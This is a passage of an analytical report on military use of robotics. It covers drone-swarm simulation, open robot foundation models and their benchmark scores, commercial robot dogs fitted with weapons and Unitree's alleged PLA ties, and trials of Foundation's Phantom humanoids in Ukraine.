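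In *Implementation of UAV Coordination Based on a Hierarchical Multi-UAV Simulation Platform* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2020), six simulated drones searched a large area for a person. Each covered its own part of the area and ran an image-recognition network on its camera feed, and the fifth drone found the person. In a second demonstration, nine drones rearranged themselves into a cube, a pyramid and a triangle. An algorithm assigned the positions so as to minimise the total distance flown, and each drone steered by comparing its position with its neighbours'.

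XTDrone is fairly closely linked to real aircraft. Its layers partly copy the design of a swarm of 21 fixed-wing aircraft that the same university flew, and PX4 and ROS also run on real drones. But in the formation demonstration, the simulator gave each drone the exact positions of the others. Real drones have to measure these positions, which is difficult when satellite positioning is jammed. Both papers mention military and civilian uses of drones, but neither describes a PLA unit using XTDrone. Panerati and colleagues, who compared XTDrone with their own software, class it as mainly a simulation tool.

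### Robot foundation models

A walking policy usually controls one type of robot and does little besides walking. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on many robots and tasks, which developers can adapt to a new robot or task. Most of these models control arms and hands. The models take in camera images, joint positions and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the tray", and return a series of movement commands. Several companies publish their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained numbers that make up the network.

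In April, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a three-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots. One part of the model interprets the images and the instruction and breaks the task into steps. The other produces motor commands by starting with random numbers and refining them in a few passes. Much of the training data was 20,854 hours of video from cameras worn by people in factories, shops, hospitals and homes. Increasing this video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the average rate of task completion. This matters because filming people at work is much cheaper than recording robots that an operator has to guide by hand. NVIDIA released the model under Apache 2.0, the same licence as ROS 2.

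Two newer models learned mainly from video and predict both the robot's actions and what its cameras will see next. *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, a German company best known for image generation, has seven billion parameters. *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) introduces a 27-billion-parameter model that Runway, an American video company, released under the Apache 2.0 license in November. Runway found that ordinary web video was as useful for the first stage of training as recordings of remotely operated robots. In China, Xiaomi also published an open model in August, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

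Not every developer is becoming more open. The American company Physical Intelligence published its first model, π0, in February 2025 and the weights of its successor, π0.5, that September. Since October 2026 it has offered its latest models through an online service. Customers upload their data, and the company runs the model on its own servers.

To adapt a downloaded model, a developer first describes the new robot's cameras, joints and command format to the software. An operator then guides the robot through the task many times while the computer records the images and movements. The developer continues the model's training on these recordings, which is called fine-tuning. NVIDIA's example run for GR00T uses a single graphics card and 2,000 updates. A method called LoRA needs less computing power because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

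Attempts to adapt a robot AI model to a different robot can fail. When Physical Intelligence released π0, which it had developed for its own robots, it warned that it did not expect every attempt to use the model on other robots to succeed.

### How well the models handle unfamiliar tasks

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboLab-120, a set of 120 household tasks in a realistic simulator, mostly picking things up and putting them somewhere. The test is designed to prevent models from scoring well by memorising it. The models tested had learned from recordings of real robots and had never practised in the simulated scenes. In April the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of its attempts overall and 13.5% of those on complex tasks. GR00T N1.6, the predecessor of NVIDIA's current model, succeeded in 7.2% overall and completed none of the complex tasks, although most of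 the test's designers worked at NVIDIA.

By November, FLUX 3 Action had reached 42.9% and Praxis-1 46.2%. That is rapid progress for seven months, but a robot that fails more than half the time still needs someone beside it. The test runs in a simulator, so the percentages may not hold on real robots. The ranking probably will, because NVIDIA reports that it closely matches the ranking from RoboArena, which tests physical robots.

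Models do much better after training on the specific task. *LM-X* (2026) compared its model with GR00T N1.7 on real robots after training both on the same demonstrations. On the two tasks for the Loong S1, a robot new to LM-X, GR00T succeeded in 72.5% of trials and LM-X in 80.0%. With 20 trials per task, the difference is three trials out of 40, too few to say which model is better. Both figures are far above the RoboLab scores, which suggests that a few demonstrations on the right machine help a lot.

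Broad training appears to help most when the objects are new. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), the VLAct model scored 86.6% at clearing a table with familiar objects, compared with 73.3% for the same type of network without the broad training. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects, VLAct scored 82.5% and the other network 47.5%. The scores include credit for partly completed tasks, and each task had only ten trials.

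### What carries over to military work

Walking carries over best to military use. Rudin and colleagues retrained their policy for an ANYmal with an arm that made it about 20% heavier, without having to change the reward or the settings. An army could do the same for a quadruped that carries supplies or sensors, if the manufacturer lets users command the joints. Foundation models suit work in depots and workshops, where the objects are known, staff can record demonstrations and a dropped box can be picked up again. They are much less suited to unfamiliar buildings.

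The ground in these simulators can be steep, bumpy or slippery, but it is rigid. Mud gives way under a robot's foot and then makes the foot hard to lift out. Damage causes a similar problem, because a robot whose control policy was trained only with twelve working motors may fall when one stops. Developers can also simulate soft ground and broken motors, but this slows training, and they have to think of each failure in advance.

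Smoke and dust interfere with a robot's sensors. A LiDAR may register a cloud of smoke as a solid object, and a policy that relies on its height map will then try to step over it. Policies can be trained to rely less on a bad map, and Rudin and colleagues point to a related ANYmal project that did this and produced a very robust walker. Such training does little for a model that handles objects, because the model has to see what it is picking up.

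Praxis-1 can run on a computer small enough to fit on the robot, so unlike a model on a company's servers, it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link. Developers can also rehearse for jamming. DARPA's contest included a poor link in 2013, and Panerati and colleagues can connect real radios to their simulation. But if the robot makes a mistake while the link is jammed, its operator cannot stop it.

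Hostile people are the hardest condition to simulate. In training, the robot is pushed at random, but an opponent looks for a push that works, and can also cover a camera, block a doorway or leave a decoy. Even though nobody in RoboLab's kitchens tries to deceive the robot, the models sometimes pick up the wrong object, including in successful attempts. Near civilians or unexploded ammunition, such a mistake could kill someone. Armies that already use robots in combat can record how people react to them and train on those recordings. Other armies will have to stage such encounters or guess how people would react.

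## How did civilian robot dogs come to carry weapons?

In most known cases, someone fixed a weapon to the back of a commercial robot. The robot was often a Unitree, whether American marines, Chinese soldiers or students at a vocational college armed it. The armed appearances listed here were all shows or trials.

| Date | Event | Robot and weapon | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Arms fair in Moscow | Apparent Unitree Go1, rocket launcher | Show |
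| September 2023 | US Marine Corps test in California | Apparent Unitree Go1, rocket launcher | Trial |
| May 2024 | China–Cambodia exercise | Unitree B1, assault rifle | Show during an exercise |
| May 2024 | Evaluation by US Marine special forces | Two Ghost Robotics Vision 60s, rifles | Trial |
| August and September 2024 | US Army tests in New York and Saudi Arabia | Vision 60, rifle | Trial |
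| April 2025 | PLA video | Unitree Go2, automatic rifle | Show |
| July 2025 | Demonstration at a Chongqing college | Two Unitree robots, rifle and rocket launcher | Show |
| September 2025 | Military parade in Beijing | "Robot wolves" built for the PLA | Show |

### Trials in America, scouting in Gaza and Ukraine

On 9 September 2023, US Marines in the California desert fired an M72, a light anti-tank rocket, from a four-legged robot they called the "robotic goat". According to Bray's *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center* (2023), written for the Marine Corps, the robot was meant to carry the weapon closer to its target while a Marine with a remote trigger stayed behind cover. The article does not name the robot's maker. C4ISRNET's *Watch Marines fire rocket from creepy robot goat available on Amazon* (2023) said it appeared to be a Go1, and a video title in TWZ's *Marines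 Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* includes the tag "#Unitree".

A Marine in the video called the robot "not a mil spec platform" and said it was not what the Corps would issue to troops. It fired while wedged between two piles of sandbags and braced by a steel bar, according to Vice's *US Marines Strapped a Rocket Launcher to a Robot Dog*. The Marines therefore tested the remote trigger more than the robot's ability to reach a firing position and hold steady by itself.

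That same month, the US Army obtained a waiver from buy-American rules for two Unitree robots, on the grounds that American makers did not offer enough robots of satisfactory quality. Michael Martina, who reported on Unitree's origins for Reuters in August 2026, could not establish whether the purchase went ahead. He describes the robots as Go2s, but a letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites the waiver by number as one for two Go1s, and lists a second waiver, a year later, for a Go2.

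The American forces have preferred the Vision 60 for regular duty, which is far tougher and costs more than $165,000. Its maker, Ghost Robotics, has shipped about 1,000, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search. In 2021 the company and a gun maker, SWORD International, fitted one with a 6.5-millimetre rifle. Jiren Parikh, then chief executive of Ghost Robotics, said the company would not dictate how governments used the robots, though it sold only to the United States and its allies.

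By May 2024 the Marines' special operations command had two Vision 60 robot dogs with a remote weapon system from Onyx Industries. The system scans for people, vehicles and drones, locks on to a target and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. An Onyx executive said the robots were doing tunnel work and guarding perimeters (Altman and Parken, 2024, *Rifle-Armed Robot Dogs Now Being Tested By Marine Special Operators*). The command replied that it was only evaluating them and was "not fielding this capability at this time". It also warned that the executive's remarks might describe what Onyx had to sell, so the command's account is safer to rely on.

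The US Army tried something similar that August, when it demonstrated a rifle-armed Vision 60 alongside other anti-drone weapons at Fort Drum, New York (TWZ's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*). In September an armed Vision 60 fired at several targets in Saudi Arabia. After the publication of *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024), the Army clarified that these were static targets on the ground, so the test did not show whether a quadruped can shoot down a drone.

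Armies have also used quadrupeds in war, but as scouts. Press reports from 2024 describe Israeli troops sending Vision 60s into buildings and tunnels in Gaza, and Ukrainian soldiers trying British-supplied quadrupeds for reconnaissance near the front. In both cases the robot carried a camera where a soldier would be in danger.

### Chinese videos and the parade

In May 2024 China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed a B1, one of Unitree's larger quadrupeds, with an assault rifle during joint exercises with Cambodia. The robot moved with soldiers and armed drones through a simulated assault on a town. A Chinese soldier told CCTV that such a robot could replace people in reconnaissance and in striking targets. In July 2025 Kharon, an American investigative research firm, described the footage and two newer examples.

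One was a PLA video from that April, titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". Soldiers run beside a Go2 as it fires a rifle at a target, and a close-up shows the Unitree logo. YingYu Lin, who studies the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, thought the video reflected a "mutual understanding" between the company and the army. It may, but the logo isn't evidence of this, because it would also appear on a robot the army had bought from a shop.

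The other came from the Chongqing Vocational College of Intelligent Engineering, which the local government set up with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. One Unitree robot there carried a rifle, and another fired a rocket across an athletics field and set a target alight, to cheers. State media said students, teachers and a military training team developed the display. It is weak evidence about the PLA's plans, but quite good evidence that arming a robot dog takes no great skill.

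None of this footage shows what an army would need to know before relying on such a weapon, including how often the robot hit its target, at what range, and how reliable its radio link was.

The quadrupeds at the September 2025 parade in Beijing belong to a different line of development. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes them as robotic wolves that can act autonomously. Wuba Intelligent Technology, part of the state-owned arms group China South Industries, makes the Robot Wolf. An AI-generated timeline beside Caixin's *Chinese Robot Startup Unitree Gears Up for Market Debut* (2025) mentions a quadruped in the parade that resembled Unitree's designs, but the timeline is too weak a source to establish that Unitree made it.

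The PLA has since used the robot wolves in mock beach landings and, in March 2026, in an urban warfare drill. CCTV claimed that the latest version finds and aims at targets by itself, and that a person only decides whether to fire. An army with its own purpose-built quadruped has less need to convert civilian ones, unless it wants large numbers cheaply.

### Army research and a $1,600 robot

The American military paid for some of the research behind Unitree's robots. From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded robotics research by an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories. In 2016 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, including Gavin Kenneally, did away with heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in a robot's legs. With little gearing between foot and motor, the motor itself registers when the foot hits something, and the leg can respond quickly. A Massachusetts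 Institute of Technology (MIT) laboratory whose earlier work DARPA had funded drew on these features for Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped that could do backflips.

MIT presented Mini Cheetah in 2019. A few months earlier, Ben Katz, one of its developers, had published a thesis on its actuators, the drive units in its joints. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies online. Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter".

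Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited MIT's earlier robots and Kenneally's Army-funded paper in his 2016 master's thesis, where he listed defence among the possible uses of his findings. Unitree says it developed its motors, gearing and controllers independently. Joao Ramos, who worked at the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, says the company copied Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design, but gives it full credit for the engineering that made mass production possible. The American researchers had published their results openly, and Martina found nothing underhanded in Unitree's use of them.

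Kenneally founded Ghost Robotics on the same research. The company developed the Vision 60, a rugged machine for soldiers, while Unitree developed the Go2, which sells from $1,600. Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025, about eighteen times the total number of Vision 60s Ghost Robotics has ever shipped.

Civilian robot dogs came to carry weapons largely because they are cheap and easy to buy. The Marines' robot was on sale on Amazon for about $5,000. Their rocket launcher also had its own remote trigger, so firing it required no special access to the robot's software. Even if a manufacturer restricts control of the joints, it may be unable to stop someone from strapping on a weapon that works separately.

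### What the procurement records establish

It is not publicly known how the PLA acquired its Unitree robots. The company says it does not sell to China's military. Kharon looked at another possible route, through universities, which make up a large share of Unitree's customers in China.

Its researchers examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of the universities that had bought Unitree products held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. One of these, the Harbin Institute of Technology, has been on the US Entity List since 2020 for trying to obtain American technology for Chinese missile programmes. American companies need a licence to supply organisations on that list. Nanjing University of Aeronautics, another customer, was added to it soon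 afterwards for acquiring American goods to support PLA programmes.

The most suggestive record comes from North University of China, which is known for its weapons research. In December 2022 it described a Unitree purchase as being for "weapon science and technology". The phrase is probably the name of an academic discipline, because the House committee's letter gives the title of a notice from the same month as "Ordnance Science and Technology - First-Class Discipline Construction Project". The purchase still put a Unitree robot in a weapons department, whether or not the staff armed it.

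Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The committee also says that Unitree sold robots to Beihang University, but the notice it cites is about force-feedback gloves. It reports a formal partnership between Unitree and Jianshe, an arms maker involved in the robot wolf, based on a social-media post and an article whose title calls the cooperation speculation. In April 2026 Kharon traced a less direct connection through Baweitong, a Hangzhou data company that had released a firefighting robot with Unitree and separately signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba, but having a partner in common does not show that Unitree supplied parts for a weapon.

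Kharon's university findings are solid on who bought the robots, but they do not trace any robot from a campus to a PLA unit. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that such sales are a problem because a robot bought for "biomechanics research" could end up in a targeting system without anyone outside knowing. This lack of visibility is a good reason to worry about university sales, but also to be careful about claiming that the PLA got robots through them, especially when a soldier could have ordered a Go2 online.

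### Incentives without orders

*The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, by the policy analyst Charles Sun (2026), gives the most developed explanation of how a civilian company ends up in this position. Sun accepts that Unitree did not seek out the military. In his account, the Chinese state never had to order the company to do anything, because each sensible business decision brought it closer to the defence industry.

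The process began when the industry ministry named Unitree a "Little Giant", a status for promising specialised firms that gives access to lower taxes, cheap finance and public contracts. Unitree's home city, Hangzhou, chose it as one of six favoured technology companies. Unitree received 75.9 million yuan in tax incentives in the first nine months of 2025. Universities, which the government had told in 2017 to do more defence research, then became important buyers. In November 2025 the ministry made Wang a vice-chair of its committee on standards for humanoid robots, where he sits with representatives of a defence conglomerate and several military-linked universities. Sun expects the standards to include military requirements as a result.

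Sun argues persuasively that a ban on one company would leave the rest of the system intact, but the incentives are less distinctive than he suggests. The tax benefits were worth under 7% of Unitree's revenue of 1.15 billion yuan in those nine months, and many countries give technology companies tax relief for research. His figure for university sales, 73.6% of revenue from the research and education channel, is for humanoids, whereas the armed robots were quadrupeds.

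His account also explains the company's growth better than the arming of its robots. US Marines put a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot without any direct help from Chinese industrial policy. Both the Marines and the PLA had access to a cheap, capable machine that anyone could buy. Chinese subsidies helped make it cheap, and in that way contributed to both cases.

### Does the prospectus admit military funding?

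In March 2026, Unitree applied to list its shares in Shanghai. Sun read the 364-page prospectus and found state-linked investors and tax breaks but no reference to defence, the military or the PLA. Kharon also found no mention of military ties in the filings. Sun writes that "the absence is itself the evidence", but this is the weakest step in his argument, because a company with no military business would also have left the subject out.

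By contrast, analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies write that Unitree acknowledged in the March filings that it had received money from sources connected to the Chinese military, but they do not cite a passage.

Unitree's revised prospectus from May, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), lists research, industrial inspection, emergency rescue and services as the main uses of its quadrupeds. The shareholders named in the glossary include the technology companies Tencent and Meituan and several state-backed funds, one of them linked to China Mobile. The glossary does not describe any of them as military. The foundation's analysts may have counted state-backed investors as connected to the military. If so, they inferred the connection themselves, and Unitree did not admit to it.

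This evidence does not support the claim of an admission. Unitree announced another version of the prospectus on 31 July 2026, after the Pentagon had put the company on its list of Chinese military companies, but a disclosure in that version could not support a claim about the March filings.

### The pledge of October 2022

The robot makers had anticipated the problem. In August 2022, a quadruped that closely resembled Unitree's Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at a Moscow arms fair. Unitree co-founder Chen Li said all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military applications. The company also said it could not trace the robot's origin, and blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022).

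Two months later Unitree signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. Scott explains in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* that Open Robotics helped to write the letter after a year of discussions with other companies. The signatories said that people had been publicising "makeshift efforts" to arm commercial robots, and that this would damage public trust in the whole technology.

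*General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, which also appears on the website of ANYbotics, a signatory, contains two firm promises. The companies would not arm their general-purpose robots or the software they developed for them, and they would "not support others to do so". They also promised to review customers' intended uses of the robots, but only "when possible", and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

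The companies did not define "weaponize" in their pledge, set up a body to check compliance or agree on a penalty for breaking it. They also said they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They asked the rest of the industry not to "enable" the arming of robots, but left that word out of their own promise. A company that sells an unmodified robot to a stranger arguably enables whatever the buyer does with it, but it would be hard to say that the company supports it.

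The promise about software was harder still to put into practice. Open Robotics could decline to build weapons itself, but its licence already let any army use ROS. Ghost Robotics, whose quadrupeds were the most likely to be armed, did not sign the pledge.

North University of China bought its Unitree equipment within about two months of the pledge. A review of intended uses should have caught this kind of customer, if Unitree was in a position to carry one out. The Marines' test followed in 2023 and the PLA footage in 2024 and 2025. Kharon asked Unitree about its sales to military-linked universities and about the PLA's use of its robots, and received no reply. Unitree's silence may not mean much. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points out that under Chinese rules introduced in March 2025, the company could break the law by disclosing what it knows about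 the PLA's use.

Unitree publicly answered its critics in late summer 2025, as it prepared to sell shares. It said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. The public record contains no evidence that Unitree fitted the weapon in any of these cases, so it seems to have kept its promise not to arm robots. There is little sign that its promise to look at customers' plans had any effect.

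Boston Dynamics still has a policy against arming its robots, which states, "We prohibit weaponization." It is also better placed than Unitree to enforce such a policy. Spot costs about $75,000, and Boston Dynamics can question a buyer before a sale of that size. Unitree sells thousands of cheap robots a year, many of them through retailers and resellers, and it said in 2022 that it could not tell where a particular robot had gone.

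## What have humanoid robots done in military hands?

Humanoid robots have done very little military work so far. In the best-documented case, two American robots moved supplies in dangerous parts of Ukraine in 2026. Most of the public information about their performance comes from the company that built them. China has shown its military humanoids only in demonstrations. By comparison, Ukraine's wheeled and tracked robots do thousands of jobs a month.

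### Two Phantoms in Ukraine

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, unveiled the Phantom MK-1 in October 2025. The robot is about 175 centimetres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms. In February 2026 the company sent two of them to Ukraine for tests that the US government supported and Ukrainian officials helped conduct, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* reports that Foundation calls this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre.

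Accounts of the robots' work differ. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions*, which retells a report by TIME magazine, lists their first task as reconnaissance on the front line. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, later described mainly logistics, such as delivering and retrieving cargo, in an interview that Kravchenko summarises in *CNBC: Startup linked to Trumpʼs son tests humanoid combat robots in Ukraine*. RBC-Ukraine's *Robots in real war* (2026) describes the robots carrying ammunition to positions under fire, but it cites Militarnyi, whose article mentions only "dangerous areas". The safest reading is that the two robots carried light loads and did some scouting. None of these accounts gives the number of trips, the distances or how often the robots fell.

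It is also unclear whether the trial involved weapons. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. Pathak told the BBC that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine, while an American pilot project covered handling weapons but not firing them, according to humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. Neither article describes a Phantom firing a weapon in Ukraine.

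It is also not publicly known how operators steered the robots. In November 2025 Foundation said that Phantoms would not be autonomous and that people would operate them and decide whether to fire, according to Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025). The company has also described a more independent mode, in which an operator sets a goal, such as moving supplies or mapping a building, and software called Cortex, which has learned from demonstrations of the task, works out the movements.

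How well a Phantom withstands jamming would depend largely on how it is controlled. Militarnyi lists jamming and false signals as general risks of humanoids, not as findings of the trial, so how the robots perform under jamming remains unknown.

The MK-1's physical limits are clearer. It could carry only about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof and had too little battery life for large-scale use. InternetUA reports that the trials also showed that it needed stronger joints and a way to get up after a fall. According to humanoid.guide, the MK-1 has no battery, which is hard to reconcile with carrying cargo in the field. The robot the BBC saw may have differed from the two in Ukraine.

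Journalists have watched the MK-1 do much simpler things than Foundation plans for it. The BBC saw it walk, handle children's blocks and keep its balance when pushed, but its hands lacked the strength and dexterity for demanding work. After a demonstration at Newsweek's headquarters, *Ultimate Warrior?* (Miller, 2025) reported that there was "still a ways to go". In February 2026 a Phantom held a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16 rifle for TIME, whose report appears in The Independent's *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), but holding a gun is much easier than aiming it, absorbing the recoil and reloading.

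### The successor, and the company's plans

Foundation planned to launch the Phantom MK-2 in April 2026, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing* (2026), but did not unveil it until November. According to the company's specifications, the new model addresses most of the problems found in Ukraine. Those specifications, given below, are taken from SecurityLab's *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики* (2026).

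| | Phantom MK-1 | Phantom MK-2, according to Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Load | About 20 kg | Up to 90 kg, held close to the body |
| Battery | Too little for large-scale use | 3 kWh, for four to six hours, or less at full load |
| Water and dust | No full protection | IP67, meaning dust-tight and able to survive brief immersion |
| After a fall | Cannot get up | Designed to get up unaided |

Crews should also be able to replace a damaged joint module on the spot, which would be an advantage near a front line. Foundation says its new software, Cortex II, can learn some tasks from 60 demonstrations.

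The company has released footage of the MK-2 lifting loads on a test rig and working in water and dust. SecurityLab notes that no independent test has confirmed that the robot can carry its maximum load in bad weather. In June, RBC-Ukraine expected the new model to reach Ukraine for testing by the end of 2026. By early December, there was no public report of its arrival.

Foundation's production targets have been much less reliable than its engineering. In December 2025 it planned to build 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027, according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025). By June 2026 the target was up to 50,000 by the end of 2027. In July Pathak promised a factory in October with capacity for 5,000 robots a year, according to 刘's *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (2026). In November the company planned to start production in early 2027 with a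 few hundred robots and reach several thousand by the end of the year, roughly a tenth of its original goal for 2027.

Even the smaller goal is in doubt, because Foundation is short of money. It missed its payroll on 30 October, and its workers have lost their health insurance, IBTimes UK reported in *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026). Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, was considering investing $150 million, but the deal had not closed when Faisal (2026) reported on it in *South Korea's Base Group Prepares a $150 Million Lifeline*. On 25 November Pathak fired his co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran who had been pressing him to repay a company loan. LeBlanc sued, Faisal (2026) reported in *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit*. No court has ruled on either man's accusations.

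The founders' plans for combat also go far beyond the evidence. Pathak has spoken of "frontline weaponisation", in which robots engage threats, and wanted to field Foundation's technology with the US military within 12 to 18 months of the Ukrainian trial. LeBlanc wanted Phantom to use any weapon a person can. He also argued that huge armies of humanoids would eventually cancel out any enemy's tactical advantage, much as nuclear deterrents do. Two robots that could each carry 20 kilograms do not test that idea. For now, Foundation and the Pentagon say that a person must authorise any lethal decision.

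### American contracts

Foundation has research contracts worth a combined $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force to test robots in inspection, logistics and weapons-related tasks. According to a passage from TIME on the blog prorevnews (2026), they include a Phase 3 award from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which funds small companies' research in stages. TIME says this effectively makes Foundation an approved military vendor. The award is not a large order for robots, and InternetUA says it is unclear whether the early research deals will lead to one.

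*Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the $24 million in contracts came with Boardwalk Robotics, which Foundation bought in 2024. TIME had already reported the contracts in March, only weeks after the robots arrived in Ukraine, although RBC-Ukraine presents them as a reward for success there. The president's son Eric Trump is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called the arrangement "corruption". The Marine Corps was due to test Phantom in "methods of entry", or ways of getting into buildings.

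A smaller Air Force project gives a humanoid the more realistic job of helping to inspect aircraft. On 1 December 2026 the Air Force awarded the American company Asylon $1,999,698 to add Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, to a team of inspection robots at a repair depot in Georgia. Asylon's drones already examine the upper surfaces of the aircraft while its four-legged robots work from the floor. Inspecting a C-130 transport plane or an F-15 fighter can take days, and the project aims to cut that time by up to half, with one person supervising at least five robots.

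Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) argues that what the Air Force really bought is the software that assigns work to the robots. The contract's topic, "Humanoid Robotic Fleet Management", supports this. Humanoids also need level floors, nearby power and staff who can pick them up, which a depot has and a battlefield lacks. Inspecting aircraft does not break the 2022 pledge against arming robots, which Agility signed.

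### Chinese demonstrations and PLA scenarios

China planned to show a "humanoid robot soldier" to the public for the first time at the Zhuhai airshow from 7 to 13 December 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *中国の人型ロボット兵士が初公開へ* (2026). In footage released beforehand by the state broadcaster CCTV, an adult-sized robot in camouflage, a helmet and body armour crouches and crawls at a weapons test range, then works with three robot wolves on a mock battlefield.

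CCTV says developers have built prototypes for combat engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical, biological and radiological hazards. *Robot Soldiers In The Making?* (Sruti, 2026) describes similar roles. According to iNews24's *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업* (2026), it is not known whether any combat unit has the robots or how the PLA would use them. The only evidence of what this robot can do is a demonstration in which someone off camera may have been steering it.

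But PLA writers are considering roles well beyond hazardous support work. In August 2026, the World Humanoid Robot Games in China featured boxing, dancing and a 100-metre race in which some robots beat Usain Bolt's time. The PLA's official newspaper published its own conclusions two days after the Games ended, according to AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026). Chinese military researchers have modelled humanoids as part of an urban assault force and as infiltrators behind enemy lines, according to The Star's *From dance floor to war* (2026).

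These scenarios are evidence of interest, but they do not show that the robots could carry out the missions. Anyone who models a humanoid in an assault has to assume how well it climbs, shoots and recovers from a fall, but those abilities are in doubt. Speed on a running track doesn't show that a robot could carry out an assault, because a track has no rubble, closed doors or people trying to knock the robot over.

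Evidence from other countries is thinner. TIME names Russia alongside China as a developer of the technology. South Korea's clearest link to military humanoids is Base Group's possible investment in Foundation. There is no good public evidence that the Russian or South Korean armed forces use humanoids.

### Wheels and tracks on the same front

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 7,000 operations in January 2026, according to figures that eWeek attributes to Brave1, the country's defence technology programme. By August the monthly total had passed 25,000, or about 800 a day. Most of the missions that eWeek describes were supply runs. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make ground robots. By comparison, the only known humanoid contribution is two robots that are being tested.

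Carrying capacity explains part of the difference. Moving 200 kilograms of ammunition would take an MK-1 ten trips, and each trip would expose it to drones and artillery. An MK-2 would need three trips if it performs as promised. A wheeled or tracked vehicle can be built wider and heavier without becoming harder to balance.

Cost is another problem. Militarnyi puts the price of a Phantom at about $150,000, while Pathak said in July that the government would pay $300,000 for each defence model. Ukraine says it has hit thousands of Russian ground robots, so an army that relied on such machines would have to expect heavy losses. Replacing 3,000 Phantoms would cost $450 million at the lower price. Foundation hopes eventually to build a robot for less than $20,000, but it has not come close.

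In *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, Amir (2026) reported in July that Ukraine was interested in combat humanoids, but expected costs and technical limits to favour simpler wheeled machines in the short term. The mission counts support that judgement.

### Is a human shape worth the trouble?

The argument for humanoids is that wars are fought in places built for people. A robot with legs, arms and hands could in principle open a door, climb a ladder, drive an existing truck and use a soldier's tools, so an army would not have to redesign them for machines. LeBlanc gives the example of bunkers, which flying drones may be unable to enter. Pathak points to buildings with narrow passages where soldiers are easy targets. CCTV also argues that humanoids could use existing facilities and equipment, and suggests pairing them with quadrupeds so that each does the tasks that suit its body.

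LeBlanc also says that a humanoid could confuse the enemy because its heat signature is similar to a person's. Such a decoy may save a soldier's life, but it is expensive at $150,000.

The best argument for a human shape is hands, because quadrupeds already climb stairs and the armed robot dogs carried their weapons on their backs, with no need for fingers to pull a trigger. But hands are among the least developed parts of humanoid robots. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps told the BBC that commercial humanoids can barely manage warehouse packing, let alone reliably open doors or fight in complex terrain.

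Many joints also mean many possible failures. The MK-1 has about 20 motors, and Militarnyi notes that each has to work reliably. Suppose that each motor has a probability p of lasting through a mission, that failures are independent and that any one of them stops the robot. The chance that all n motors last is then

P = pⁿ

If each motor has a 99% chance of lasting a mission, a robot with 20 motors completes 82% of its missions without a breakdown, compared with 96% for a vehicle with four. These numbers are illustrative, and a humanoid with a broken wrist might still be able to walk back. But a failed knee or ankle will probably make it fall, whereas a vehicle that loses a motor usually stays upright. Seals can keep water and dust out of the joints, but they give little protection from shrapnel.

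Balancing also uses energy. A parked vehicle can switch off its motors, while a standing humanoid has to keep correcting its posture or lie down and get up again. If the MK-2's 3-kilowatt-hour battery lasts four to six hours, the robot draws 500 to 750 watts on average. It would have to recharge or change its battery several times a day, despite LeBlanc's claim that robots do not tire. A charging point near the front needs power and protection.

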